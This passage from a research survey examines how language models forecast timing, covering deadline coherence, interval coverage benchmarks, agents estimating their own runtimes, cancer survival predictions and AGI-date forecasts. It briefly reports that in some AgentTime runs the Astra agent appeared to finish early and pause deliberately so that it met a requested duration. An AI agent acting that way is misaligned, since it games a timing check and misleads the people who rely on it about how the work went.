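Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found the same weakness in examples from 150 prediction-market questions. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines saying that such a rise was likely, it switched to "yes". The headlines were about a possibility, but the question required a government to act before a deadline. News did not always lower accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy on financial questions rose from 40% to 68% with news, although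 that is a difference of only seven questions.

SocietyBench's other results seem to conflict with the idea that models expect too much to happen. The six models' average score was 60.3 for events that happened and 76.1 for events that did not, which suggests that they expected too little to happen. Both findings would follow if a model's probabilities changed too little with the length of the window, so that they were too high at 7 days and too low at 90. The published averages combine all the window lengths, so they can't be used to check this explanation.

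### Deadlines that have to agree

Anything that has happened by June has also happened by December, so a forecaster's probability for June shouldn't exceed the one for December. This requirement is called deadline coherence here. Suppose a model gives 40% for June and 30% for December. Anyone who bets at those odds can be made to lose money whatever happens. For 40 cents, a trader can sell them a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens by June, and for 30 cents, buy the same bet on December from them. The trader keeps the ten-cent difference if the event happens by June, because the payouts cancel out, or if it doesn't happen by December, because neither bet pays. If it happens between June and December, the trader gains a further dollar.

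Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure how far a model's forecasts contradict each other. They asked the model each question separately and checked the answers against ten logical rules. Under the rule that applies to deadlines, if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. A pair of forecasts failed if the guaranteed profit exceeded a small threshold. Forecasts of 40% for June and 30% for December would just fail.

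OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 27% of the implication pairs taken from forecasting platforms and 18% of those based on news articles. It did much worse on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, failing 58% and 52% of the time, respectively. The pairs covered all kinds of implications, so the failure rate for deadlines alone could be higher or lower.

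Two years later, better models still make such errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took questions from ForecastBench and generated chains in which each event implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%. In some chains, GPT-5.1, with access to news, gave an event a higher probability than one it implies. The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. This reduced the total size of the errors by about 82% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

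Coherence accounted for little of that gain. When the researchers moved the probabilities to the nearest coherent set, every contradiction disappeared, but the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. Without the written reasoning, their trained model gained just 2.7%. Paleka and colleagues had also made GPT-4o mini more coherent without reliably making it more accurate. If the probabilities for different deadlines contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but coherence is much weaker evidence that they are right.

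*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results from a benchmark called Prophet Arena, where most models scored very well on logical chains. Each chain consists of possible outcomes of a single event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked about each event separately. Models may give more consistent answers when one prompt includes all the options. If so, a user who asks about June in one conversation and December in another is more likely to get contradictory answers than one who asks about both together.

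Putting the probabilities in the correct order is also a weak requirement. A model that gives 30% by the end of June and 31% by the end of December passes the check. But if the forecast period began on January 1 and the risk stayed constant, the December figure should be 51%. The model's figures imply that an event that hasn't happened by the end of June has only a 1.4% chance of happening in the next six months. That would make sense for a bill whose only vote is in May, but it would be strange for a volcanic eruption. No simple rule can set how fast the probability should rise, because that depends on the event.

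These checks are especially useful for distant events because nobody has to wait for an outcome. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which anyone can run on a model today. The same approach would work for the ageing pill. Taken literally, a model's forecast that the pill will arrive "within three to five years" implies a probability near zero for a deadline three years away and near 100% for one five years away. If the model gives 25% and 40% instead, its original window was much narrower than its own probabilities justify.

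### Scoring the doubt as well as the date

Tests that ask for a date have so far mainly measured how close the predicted date is to the real one. SocietyBench collects no confidence with its dates, and FOReCAst could only estimate confidence roughly from the probabilities of words. If two models both predicted 14 May, one because a court had scheduled a hearing for that day and the other only because it had to give a date, SocietyBench would give them the same date score. Neither test can therefore distinguish a justified date from a falsely precise one. Deadline tests avoid this problem because the question supplies the date.

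A better test would ask for a distribution over dates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to get one, in which the model gives a date for every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th. Bots already submit distributions for numeric questions on Metaculus. In spring 2026, they scored 3.5 points better than the professionals on 21 such questions, although they did slightly worse on yes-or-no questions. The sample is tiny and the questions ask for quantities, not dates, but current systems can clearly handle the format. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions, which ask for percentiles in this way, to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

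The usual score for such an answer is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For every possible deadline, it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and whether the event had happened by then, as the Brier score does, and adds up the results over time. When a forecaster gives a single date with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the size of the gap between that date and the actual one.

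In the 20% example, a forecaster who gives the correct distribution gets an average CRPS of 2.2 years. Spreading all the probability evenly between years three and five gives 2.9, and naming only the median date gives 3.1. Leaving out the uncertainty entirely therefore worsens the average score by 0.9 years.

The CRPS can also score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. An examiner can decide in advance to count only deadlines up to the end of 2028. If the ageing pill isn't on sale by then, a forecast that gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2027 will have a poor score, and one that put most of its probability on the 2040s will have a good one. A forecast can allow for "never" by letting its probabilities level off below 100%. The same answers would also give the coverage of a model's 80% ranges, which run from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

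## Are the ranges that models state wide enough?

To tell whether a forecaster's ranges are generally too narrow, an examiner has to ask for many ranges and measure their coverage, the share that contain the true answer. Even a hundred 80% ranges give only a rough estimate, because a calibrated forecaster could easily get anywhere from 72 to 88 of them right. Most researchers who measured coverage asked models about quantities instead of dates, so applying their results to dates is an inference.

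### Charging for width and for misses

A very wide range almost always contains the truth, so the Winkler interval score penalizes width as well as misses, and lower scores are better. The score starts as the width of the range. If the truth falls outside the range, the score adds the distance to the nearer end, multiplied by 2 and divided by the share of misses expected at the stated confidence. An 80% range should miss 20% of the time, so each year between the range and the truth adds 10 points. For a 99% range, each year adds 200.

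An 80% range can be scored by adding its width in years to ten times the number of years by which the event falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a range of three to five years, another gives one to eleven years, and the event happens after four, they score 2 and 10. If it happens after eight, the first scores 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 and the second still scores 10. For an event with a constant 20% annual risk, the correct range of 0.5 to 10.3 years averages 14.6 points, while a range of three to five years averages 24.8.

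### Pennies, ants and tennis serves

Epstein and colleagues, who proposed the perception-tunnel theory, tested models' ranges on 1,000 estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Their benchmark, FermiEval, includes questions such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The official answers are powers of ten, so a model states its range as two whole-number exponents. A range from 10 to 12, for example, means anything from ten billion to a trillion. The researchers used half the questions to adjust the methods and the other half for testing.

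The 99% ranges from the main models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for higher confidence hardly raised this share. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

These were small, cheap models, and the instructions limited replies to fewer than 256 tokens, which left little room to work through the questions. However, GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities were less overconfident than its written answers. When the researchers built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each exponent, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. At the 90% level, the Winkler score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 because the extra width added more to the score than the reduction in misses removed. At the 99% level, the score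 improved from 238 to 191.

### Widening the ranges afterwards

Epstein and colleagues also corrected the written ranges with conformal prediction, a method that uses past misses to decide how much wider new ranges should be. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's ranges for questions with known answers.
2. For each range, measure how far the answer lies beyond the nearer end. An answer inside the range counts as a negative distance.
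3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and pick the one just large enough to give the promised coverage. With 500 questions and a 99% target, this is the 496th.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

If a chatbot's last nine 80% ranges contained the true date four times and missed it by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 years the other five times, the rule uses the eighth-smallest distance, counting each hit as zero. That distance is four years. Widening the chatbot's next range, "three to five years", by four years at each end gives minus one to nine years, or, more sensibly, "within nine years".

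On FermiEval, this brought all three models close to the stated coverage, including at 99%. The Winkler score at the 99% level fell by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by an average of 59% across the three models, compared with an average of 25% at the 90% level. The better coverage therefore outweighed the extra width, especially at 99%, where the penalty for missing was highest.

The method guarantees coverage only if the new questions are like the old ones, which is hard to ensure for distant events. Forecasts with known answers come disproportionately from events that happened early, so the correction is likely to be too small. This version also adds the same amount to every range, although four extra years would be far too much for a court ruling due next month and might not be enough for the ageing pill.

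### Quantities that nobody knew yet

The answers to FermiEval's puzzles already existed, whereas *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 larger models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from later news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%.

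Some of the questions may have been easier than true forecasts. One published example asks for the confirmed death toll, by October 2025, of an air crash that had happened in June. Coverage could therefore be lower on questions that were still open.

Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones. The models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several confidence levels gave wider ranges when asked for more confidence, but not wide enough, and the shortfall grew at higher levels. More reasoning improved some models' coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 65% at the lowest reasoning setting to 73% at the highest, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

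Qin and Andriushchenko also tested prompts that didn't specify a confidence level, which is closer to how people use chatbots, because few users ask for a percentage. Without it, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. This drop isn't a fault in itself, because the prompt no longer asked for 90% coverage. But a reader who treated such a range as nearly certain would be wrong roughly a third of the time.

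In QuantSightBench, every model tended to give wider ranges when its estimates were further off, so width carries some information about accuracy. But *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy when older models estimated obscure statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular set of medical conditions. The software around a model also affects how good its ranges are. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in five different agent programs on numerical questions about the next day. On a score that combines width and misses, where lower is better, four of the programs scored between 0.87 and 0.92 and the fifth scored 4.15.

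### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

A range can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated worlds. In one test, they paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, and replayed each from that point 1,000 times. They could then compare each forecast with a distribution of outcomes, rather than with the single outcome of a real event.

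The models read a report on each game and gave percentiles for quantities later in the game. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the outcomes, but contained between 22% and 77%. The upper percentiles in particular were too low. At 150 turns ahead, the share of outcomes above the models' 75th percentile was 56%, when it should have been at most 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

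So the models underestimated growth, and widening their ranges equally in both directions would have been a crude fix. A model that predicts too few cumulative measles cases by week 20 will also predict that the total reaches any given number later than it does.

Lee and colleagues note that some of the models' error may have been unavoidable, because they saw a written report and not the full state of the game. But a forecaster with less information can still give wider ranges. The models also ran at the lowest available reasoning settings. More capable models generally scored better, though Claude Fable did slightly worse than the much older GPT-5 on the game's numerical questions. Overall, the evidence suggests that models are improving between generations, but no model in either study reached the coverage it was asked for.

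### A year either side

The test closest to a timing forecast was about age at death. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and current age. Each model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that its guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the correct probability from official American life tables.

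For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with the width of the window. A guess of "three to five years" has a margin of one year either side, the margin at which the models were most overconfident.

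The five reasoning models guessed right 54.2% of the time across all the margins, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have achieved. Their average confidence, 53.5%, was also close to their accuracy. The other six models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, and Claude Haiku 3, the most overconfident, averaged 80% confidence. Reasoning models can therefore judge a window well when a life table describes the risk, but they may have seen that table in training, and no such table exists for the ageing pill.

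### People make the same mistake

People's ranges are too narrow as well. GPT-4o-mini's 95% ranges on FermiEval contained the right answer 59% of the time, compared with 43% for the ranges given by Yaniv and Foster's volunteers. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the model was better calibrated.

Michael and colleagues cite Moore and Healy's 2008 distinction between overprecision, which is being too certain, and overestimation, which is thinking you performed better than you did. Asking a model how sure it is of an answer mixes the two. Michael and colleagues also point out that the models show a pattern long known in people, being most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They attribute this to confidence being a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

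*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that models learn overconfidence from human writing. Both explanations could be true, and similar errors in people and models don't show which is right. Sun and colleagues also found that people who received a model's input gave more accurate answers but became more than twice as overconfident, so a person checking a model's range may not notice that it is too narrow.

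### Narrow ranges from other sources

Chatbots also pass on other people's ranges. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models notice when a reported range is impossibly narrow. In one scenario, an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports a retention rate with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. A sample of that size should give an interval roughly 3.5 to 4 points wide.

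When the researchers showed the models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified this specific flaw in the interval 95% to 100% of the time. But they also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the test doesn't show that they could tell good statistics from bad.

The researchers then put the claim in a workplace message thread with three other sources and asked for a single estimate. In the most relevant cases, the analyst disagreed with all three. In one thread, the others estimated retention at about 82%, while the analyst estimated 49%, with an interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

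The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in the thread 12% to 29% of the time, depending on the model. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley ran two similar scenarios, with other kinds of impossible statistics in place of the interval. Across all three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics gave it. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the same source made a bare claim. But they also chose it 62% to 98% of the time when it described its methods and gave no statistics, so the description accounted for much of the trust.

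Warnings helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley either told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent or gave them a checklist that named the exact flaws. They conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because models that relied less on impossible statistics after the warnings also relied less on valid ones. Some models were more selective, however. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst, the instruction to check statistics lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.24 and on valid ones by only 0.05.

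A chatbot that searches the web for the ageing pill could make a similar mistake if one article gives "2029 to 2031" after a paragraph about methods and three others deliberately leave the date open. Pradhan and Goley did not test dates, but the error would probably be harder to spot with dates because a narrow range of years usually comes with no number to check it against, such as the sample size a model can use to check a survey's interval.

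## Time estimates that can be checked against a clock or a medical record

Most of the ranges in those tests described quantities, such as a silver deficit or a count of measles cases. Two kinds of time estimate can also be checked against many known answers. A clock shows how long a model spent on a task, and hospital records show how long cancer patients lived. These durations should be easier to predict than the arrival of an ageing pill, because thousands of similar cases already exist.

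### What a model can observe about its own speed

According to Garikaparthi, a model asked how long it will take can draw on plenty of training text about how long tasks take people, and on the current time if an operator supplies it. But it has no access to how fast it is running or how long it has been writing, and its speed depends on equipment that the prompt doesn't mention. The same 200 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one) might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some companies also sell the same model at several speeds.

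This helps explain the large overestimates by GPT-5 and GPT-4o mentioned earlier. Garikaparthi's prompt also asked for "just the number and unit", so the models had no way to express doubt. Their estimates still correlated with the true durations, at 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, so Garikaparthi chose 26 harder pairs. In 11 of these, the task labelled as more difficult finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right (18%). Random guessing would get two or fewer right 3.3% of the time.

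This is weak evidence that GPT-5 does worse than chance. The other three models scored 45% to 55% on the same pairs, and if all four were guessing independently, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one would do as badly as GPT-5. Some pairs were nearly tied, such as a debugging task that took 8.3 seconds and a short story that took 8.4. GPT-5 also probably assumed that harder tasks take longer, which seems to have worked well on ordinary pairs but fails on pairs chosen to break that rule.

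A model's estimates can also become more accurate without better information about its speed. GPT-5 overestimated its run times by a median factor of 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runs, which came closer to the human-scale durations GPT-5 was already predicting.

Feedback may help more. After GPT-5 was told how far off it had been on one task, it overestimated by an average factor of 2.3 on five new tasks, compared with 13.2 on the first five. But the two sets of tasks differed, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

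### A median forecast of fifteen minutes

*AgentTime* (October 2026) tests newer models on 222 tasks, ranging from science questions to programming jobs that take hours. The models ran as agents, inside software that let them use tools and check the time. Each agent estimated how many minutes a task would take it, then attempted the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median true runtime | Typical error | Average overestimate | Compression exponent |
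|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 3 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 1.3 times | 0.89 |

The typical error is the factor by which a forecast was too long or too short, so a forecast of either half or double the true time counts as an error of two. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, although Sol usually finished in less than half that time.

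Despite the identical median, the agents did distinguish long tasks from short ones, as their compression exponents show. The compression exponent measures how much the forecasts grow as the true runtimes grow. It is the slope of the best-fit line for the logarithm of the forecast against the logarithm of the runtime. An exponent of 0 means that the forecasts don't change with the runtimes, and an exponent of 1 means that a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. With an exponent of 0.89, that forecast is about 7.8 times as long, and with 1.12 it is about 13 times as long. A forecaster with an exponent of 1 can still be inaccurate. For example, forecasts that are always exactly double the true time also have an exponent of 1.

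In a preliminary study, two older agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, varied their forecasts much less. They had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Their exponents were 0.24 and 0.19, so a run ten times as long had a forecast only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long. Opus still looked well calibrated, with an average forecast of 99 minutes and an average runtime of 85. GPT-5.5 finished in 17.5 minutes on average, so its similar forecasts were about four times too long. When Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

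The newer agents' higher exponents don't prove that models have improved this much. The programs in the preliminary study were all the same kind of job, whereas the 222 tasks varied widely. Seeing that a science question will take less time than a programming project is easier than ranking two programming projects by duration.

A user could correct part of the error by dividing each agent's forecasts by its average overestimate. This would help with Sol, whose forecasts were three times too long, but would hardly change Fable's. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly reproduces the shares of forecasts that were too high, all three agents' corrected forecasts would still typically be off by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. On the same assumption, an 80% range for Fable's 15-minute forecast would run from about 3 to 50 minutes. The prompt asked for a single number, so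 the false precision comes partly from the prompt.

### Human durations and missing clocks

Models may overestimate because they draw on human durations found in human writing, but they don't copy those durations unchanged. In about 4,100 sessions, *AgentTime* asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take the model itself, another AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For one especially large program, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. Both models therefore adjust for being faster than people, but Sol, at least, doesn't adjust enough.

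AI models can also be poor at estimating how long tasks take people. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 some example durations and asked them to estimate how long experts would need for various tasks. For software repairs, the estimates differed little between short and long jobs. For computer-security challenges, the models ranked the times broadly correctly but consistently overestimated them. The recorded times for these challenges were first-solve times, presumably set by the fastest competitors, so estimates for an ordinary expert should be somewhat longer. Even so, Liu and colleagues got much closer to the recorded times without using the task descriptions. They inferred each challenge's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, and 92% of the resulting estimates were between half and double the recorded time.

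AI systems can misjudge how long a task took even after finishing it. In Garikaparthi's study, GPT-4o received no timing information and estimated "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes. Agents with a record of their session do far better. On 23 of the *AgentTime* tasks, Sol's estimates of its own working time were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions.

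The agents' replies without these cues are more relevant to false precision. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies and Fable gave none in 8, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number, although its errors were the largest. The sample is small, and a missing number isn't necessarily an admission of ignorance, but the results suggest that some current models are more likely than others to withhold an estimate when they have no evidence for one.

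Working for a requested length of time is a different skill from forecasting. An agent can check the clock as it works and decide when to stop, but it has to make a forecast before there is anything to check. When agents were asked to work for a set period, Astra's runtimes were typically off by a factor of 1.18, Sol's by 1.77 and Fable's by 2.86, although Fable was the best forecaster of the three. In one case, Fable was supposed to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time and answered after fifteen.

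An agent can also meet a target duration by finishing early and waiting. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then paused deliberately. A job returned after exactly an hour is therefore no evidence that the agent could have predicted the work would take an hour.

### The planning fallacy runs the other way

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days. These averages exclude four students who had still not finished when the records ended two semesters later, so the real delay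 was longer.

The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Even the worst-case estimates averaged only 48.6 days. About 11% of the students finished by their best-case date and 49% by their worst-case date, so only about 38% finished between the two.

According to Buehler and colleagues, the students were optimistic because they mostly imagined the steps ahead and ignored how long earlier projects had taken. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience to their prediction. People who predicted when someone else would finish made more use of past experience, and they overestimated the time needed.

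AI agents also tend to overestimate how long tasks take, perhaps because a model is in much the same position as an outside observer. Unless an operator supplies a log, it has no memory of its earlier runs and must rely on general knowledge about similar tasks. This is conjecture, and the comparison with students is loose because a student has to deal with lectures, illnesses and other coursework, whereas an agent can work without interruption. Garikaparthi advises people who build agents to record how long each type of task takes and use those figures instead of the model's own estimates.

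### How long a patient will live

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol's survival estimates for two groups of American patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. One group came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and the other from the private records of the Providence hospital network. The test sets contained about 23,000 patients in all.

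For each patient, the model received a short description with details such as age, cancer stage, earlier treatment and genetic mutations. It then estimated the probability that the patient would be alive at each half-year mark up to ten years. The researchers compared the results with those of a random survival forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, which they trained separately on each cancer in each group.

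The language model had no such training, yet its average error was often close to the forest's.

| Patients | Average error, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average error, trained forest |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
| Prostate cancer, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

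These estimates are imprecise despite being close to a specialised model. Their average error was almost as long as the average recorded survival of the lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD, which was 2.5 years, counting patients still alive only up to their last contact.

Some of the "true" survival times were also estimates. When a patient was still alive at the last contact, the researchers estimated the time of death from the survival curve of similar patients. Only 16% of the Providence breast cancer patients had died, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues warn that their reported error for this group is probably too low.

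The language model was worse than the forest at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. The usual measure, the concordance index, is the share of pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk dies first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Even for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where the language model had the smaller average error, it scored 0.75 and the forest scored 0.82.

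In a further test, the language model gained little from the details of a case. For lung cancer patients in MSK-CHORD, its average error was 2.39 years when it knew only the state of the disease, such as its stage and whether it had progressed, and 2.35 years when it had the full description. Most of an estimate could therefore come from the state of the disease alone, even if it looks personal because it mentions the patient's age, treatment and mutations. The extra details helped the forest more in ranking these patients, raising its score from 0.70 to 0.76, while the language model's score rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

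The model increasingly underestimated survival at longer horizons. This is partly because of the test, in which the prompt and the model's survival estimates stopped at ten years, while the researchers' filled-in survival times could reach 30. But the model's average survival curve had already fallen below the real one after about three years in MSK-CHORD and five in Providence.

The clearest evidence of unjustified confidence comes from a calibration test on all of a model's predicted probabilities. If the model's survival curves are calibrated, about a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while it is between 90% and 80%, and so on. The test calculates how likely the observed pattern would be if the curves were calibrated, and a model usually fails if that probability is below 5%.

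Zambrano Chaves and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the language model was well calibrated. Their results section reports that it failed for every cancer in both groups, but their discussion describes it as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The supplementary table of test results supports the results section. It gives probabilities below 0.1% for both cancers, and the model's highest probability in the table is 1%.

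A test with thousands of patients can detect small errors, so a failure doesn't show how badly calibrated a model is. The trained forest failed for four of the five cancers in Providence, where most of the groups were larger, but passed for all five in MSK-CHORD. The language model failed on the same MSK-CHORD patients, so sample size alone can't explain its failure.

Repeating the test did not reveal these problems. When the researchers repeated the MSK-CHORD test three times, the predicted survival for a given patient typically varied by only 0.23 years. A patient who asked the same question repeatedly would get nearly the same answer each time, and might reasonably but wrongly take that as a sign of accuracy.

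### Doctors' estimates

Doctors also find it hard to predict survival. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to hospices in Chicago and asked how long each patient had to live. The doctors declined to answer for only 18 of 504 patients. Christakis and Lamont could check 468 predictions. They counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived for between two-thirds and four-thirds of the predicted time. 20% were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was only 0.28.

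These were the doctors' private estimates, so they hadn't softened them for the patients. The predictions averaged 5.3 times the actual survival, but patients who died within days raise that average a lot. If a doctor predicts a month and the patient dies the next day, the ratio is 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* lists the same study with a median prediction of 77 days, about three times the median survival of 24. Across the 17 studies in the review that asked for a length of time, overestimates outnumbered underestimates by thirteen to five.

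Doctors usually predict too much time for dying patients, while GPT-5.6 Sol predicted too little at long horizons. This doesn't show which is better, because the hospice patients were much closer to death than most patients in the cancer study, and none of these studies tested doctors and a language model on the same people.

Coarser units help somewhat. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer, doctors and nurses made joint predictions of whether each patient would live for days, weeks, or months or longer, and were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted it for only 37% of the patients who did die within a week.

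A different question can produce much better calibrated answers. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked cancer specialists in Sydney how long 90% (worst case), 50% (middle) and 10% (best case) of patients similar to the one in front of them would live. Exactly half of the 102 patients lived at least as long as the middle figure. 10% died before the worst-case figure and 17% outlived the best-case one, so the ranges contained about 73% of patients instead of the expected 80%.

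The specialists were well calibrated about groups but couldn't say when a particular person would die. Only 29% of their middle figures were within a third of the patient's actual survival time. Stockler and colleagues conclude that "a single number suggests greater precision than is warranted".

Their study covered fewer patients than Christakis and Lamont's, and the specialists recorded estimates for only half of those eligible, probably the more straightforward cases. The patients were also less ill, with a median survival of 12 months, so the wording of the question may not explain all of the improvement. But the wording did prompt the specialists to think about similar patients, much as Buehler and colleagues had prompted participants to think about earlier projects.

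### From the average to one case

Checking only Opus 4.8's average forecast or GPT-5.6 Sol's average survival error would have made the model seem better at predicting individual cases than it was. This matters because people want an estimate for a particular task or for their own illness.

Stockler and colleagues suggest a way to turn a median survival time into a range. About half of patients should live between half and double the median. A rough worst case is a sixth of the median, and a rough best case is three to four times the median. The rule comes from assuming a constant risk, as in the 20% example, where the median wait is 3.1 years. In that example, the range from half to double the median is 1.6 to 6.2 years, which has a 46% chance of containing the event. The worst case is about 0.5 years and the best case is 9 to 12 years, close to the correct 80% range of 0.5 to 10.3 years.

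The rule also fits the agents' runtimes well. Dividing Fable's forecast of 15 minutes by its average overestimate gives about 12 minutes, and half to double that is 6 to 23 minutes. If the errors follow the bell curve assumed earlier, a range made this way would contain the true runtime about 45% of the time. So instead of "15 minutes", Fable could say it has about a 45% chance of finishing in 6 to 23 minutes.

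## What models say about speculative events with no answer yet

Stockler and colleagues' rule starts from a median, which a cancer specialist can estimate from many earlier patients. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can, has no earlier cases. Nobody can yet score a model's answer about when AGI will arrive, but researchers can check whether the answer changes with the wording of the question or the options offered. They can also check whether the stated confidence matches the spread of repeated answers, and whether the reply includes the doubts expressed in the model's sources. A model could pass all these checks and still be wrong, but failing one suggests that its date is too precise.

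### Sixteen forecasts of AGI by 2030

In July 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI Predicts AGI*, asked 16 models for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%. The paper's abstract gives a median of 12.5% and attributes the highest figure to GPT-4o. Its tables give a median of 12.25%, which matches the listed forecasts, and list pplx-70b-online as highest at 47.6%, with GPT-4o at 45%.

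The prompt counted AGI as achieved if an AI system did any one of three things: won a journalism prize under a human pen name, discovered a cancer treatment alongside researchers who didn't know it was an AI, or ran a multinational company for a year at record profits. A model could therefore give a high probability because it predicted that an AI would win a journalism prize, even if it also predicted that human-level AI was decades away.

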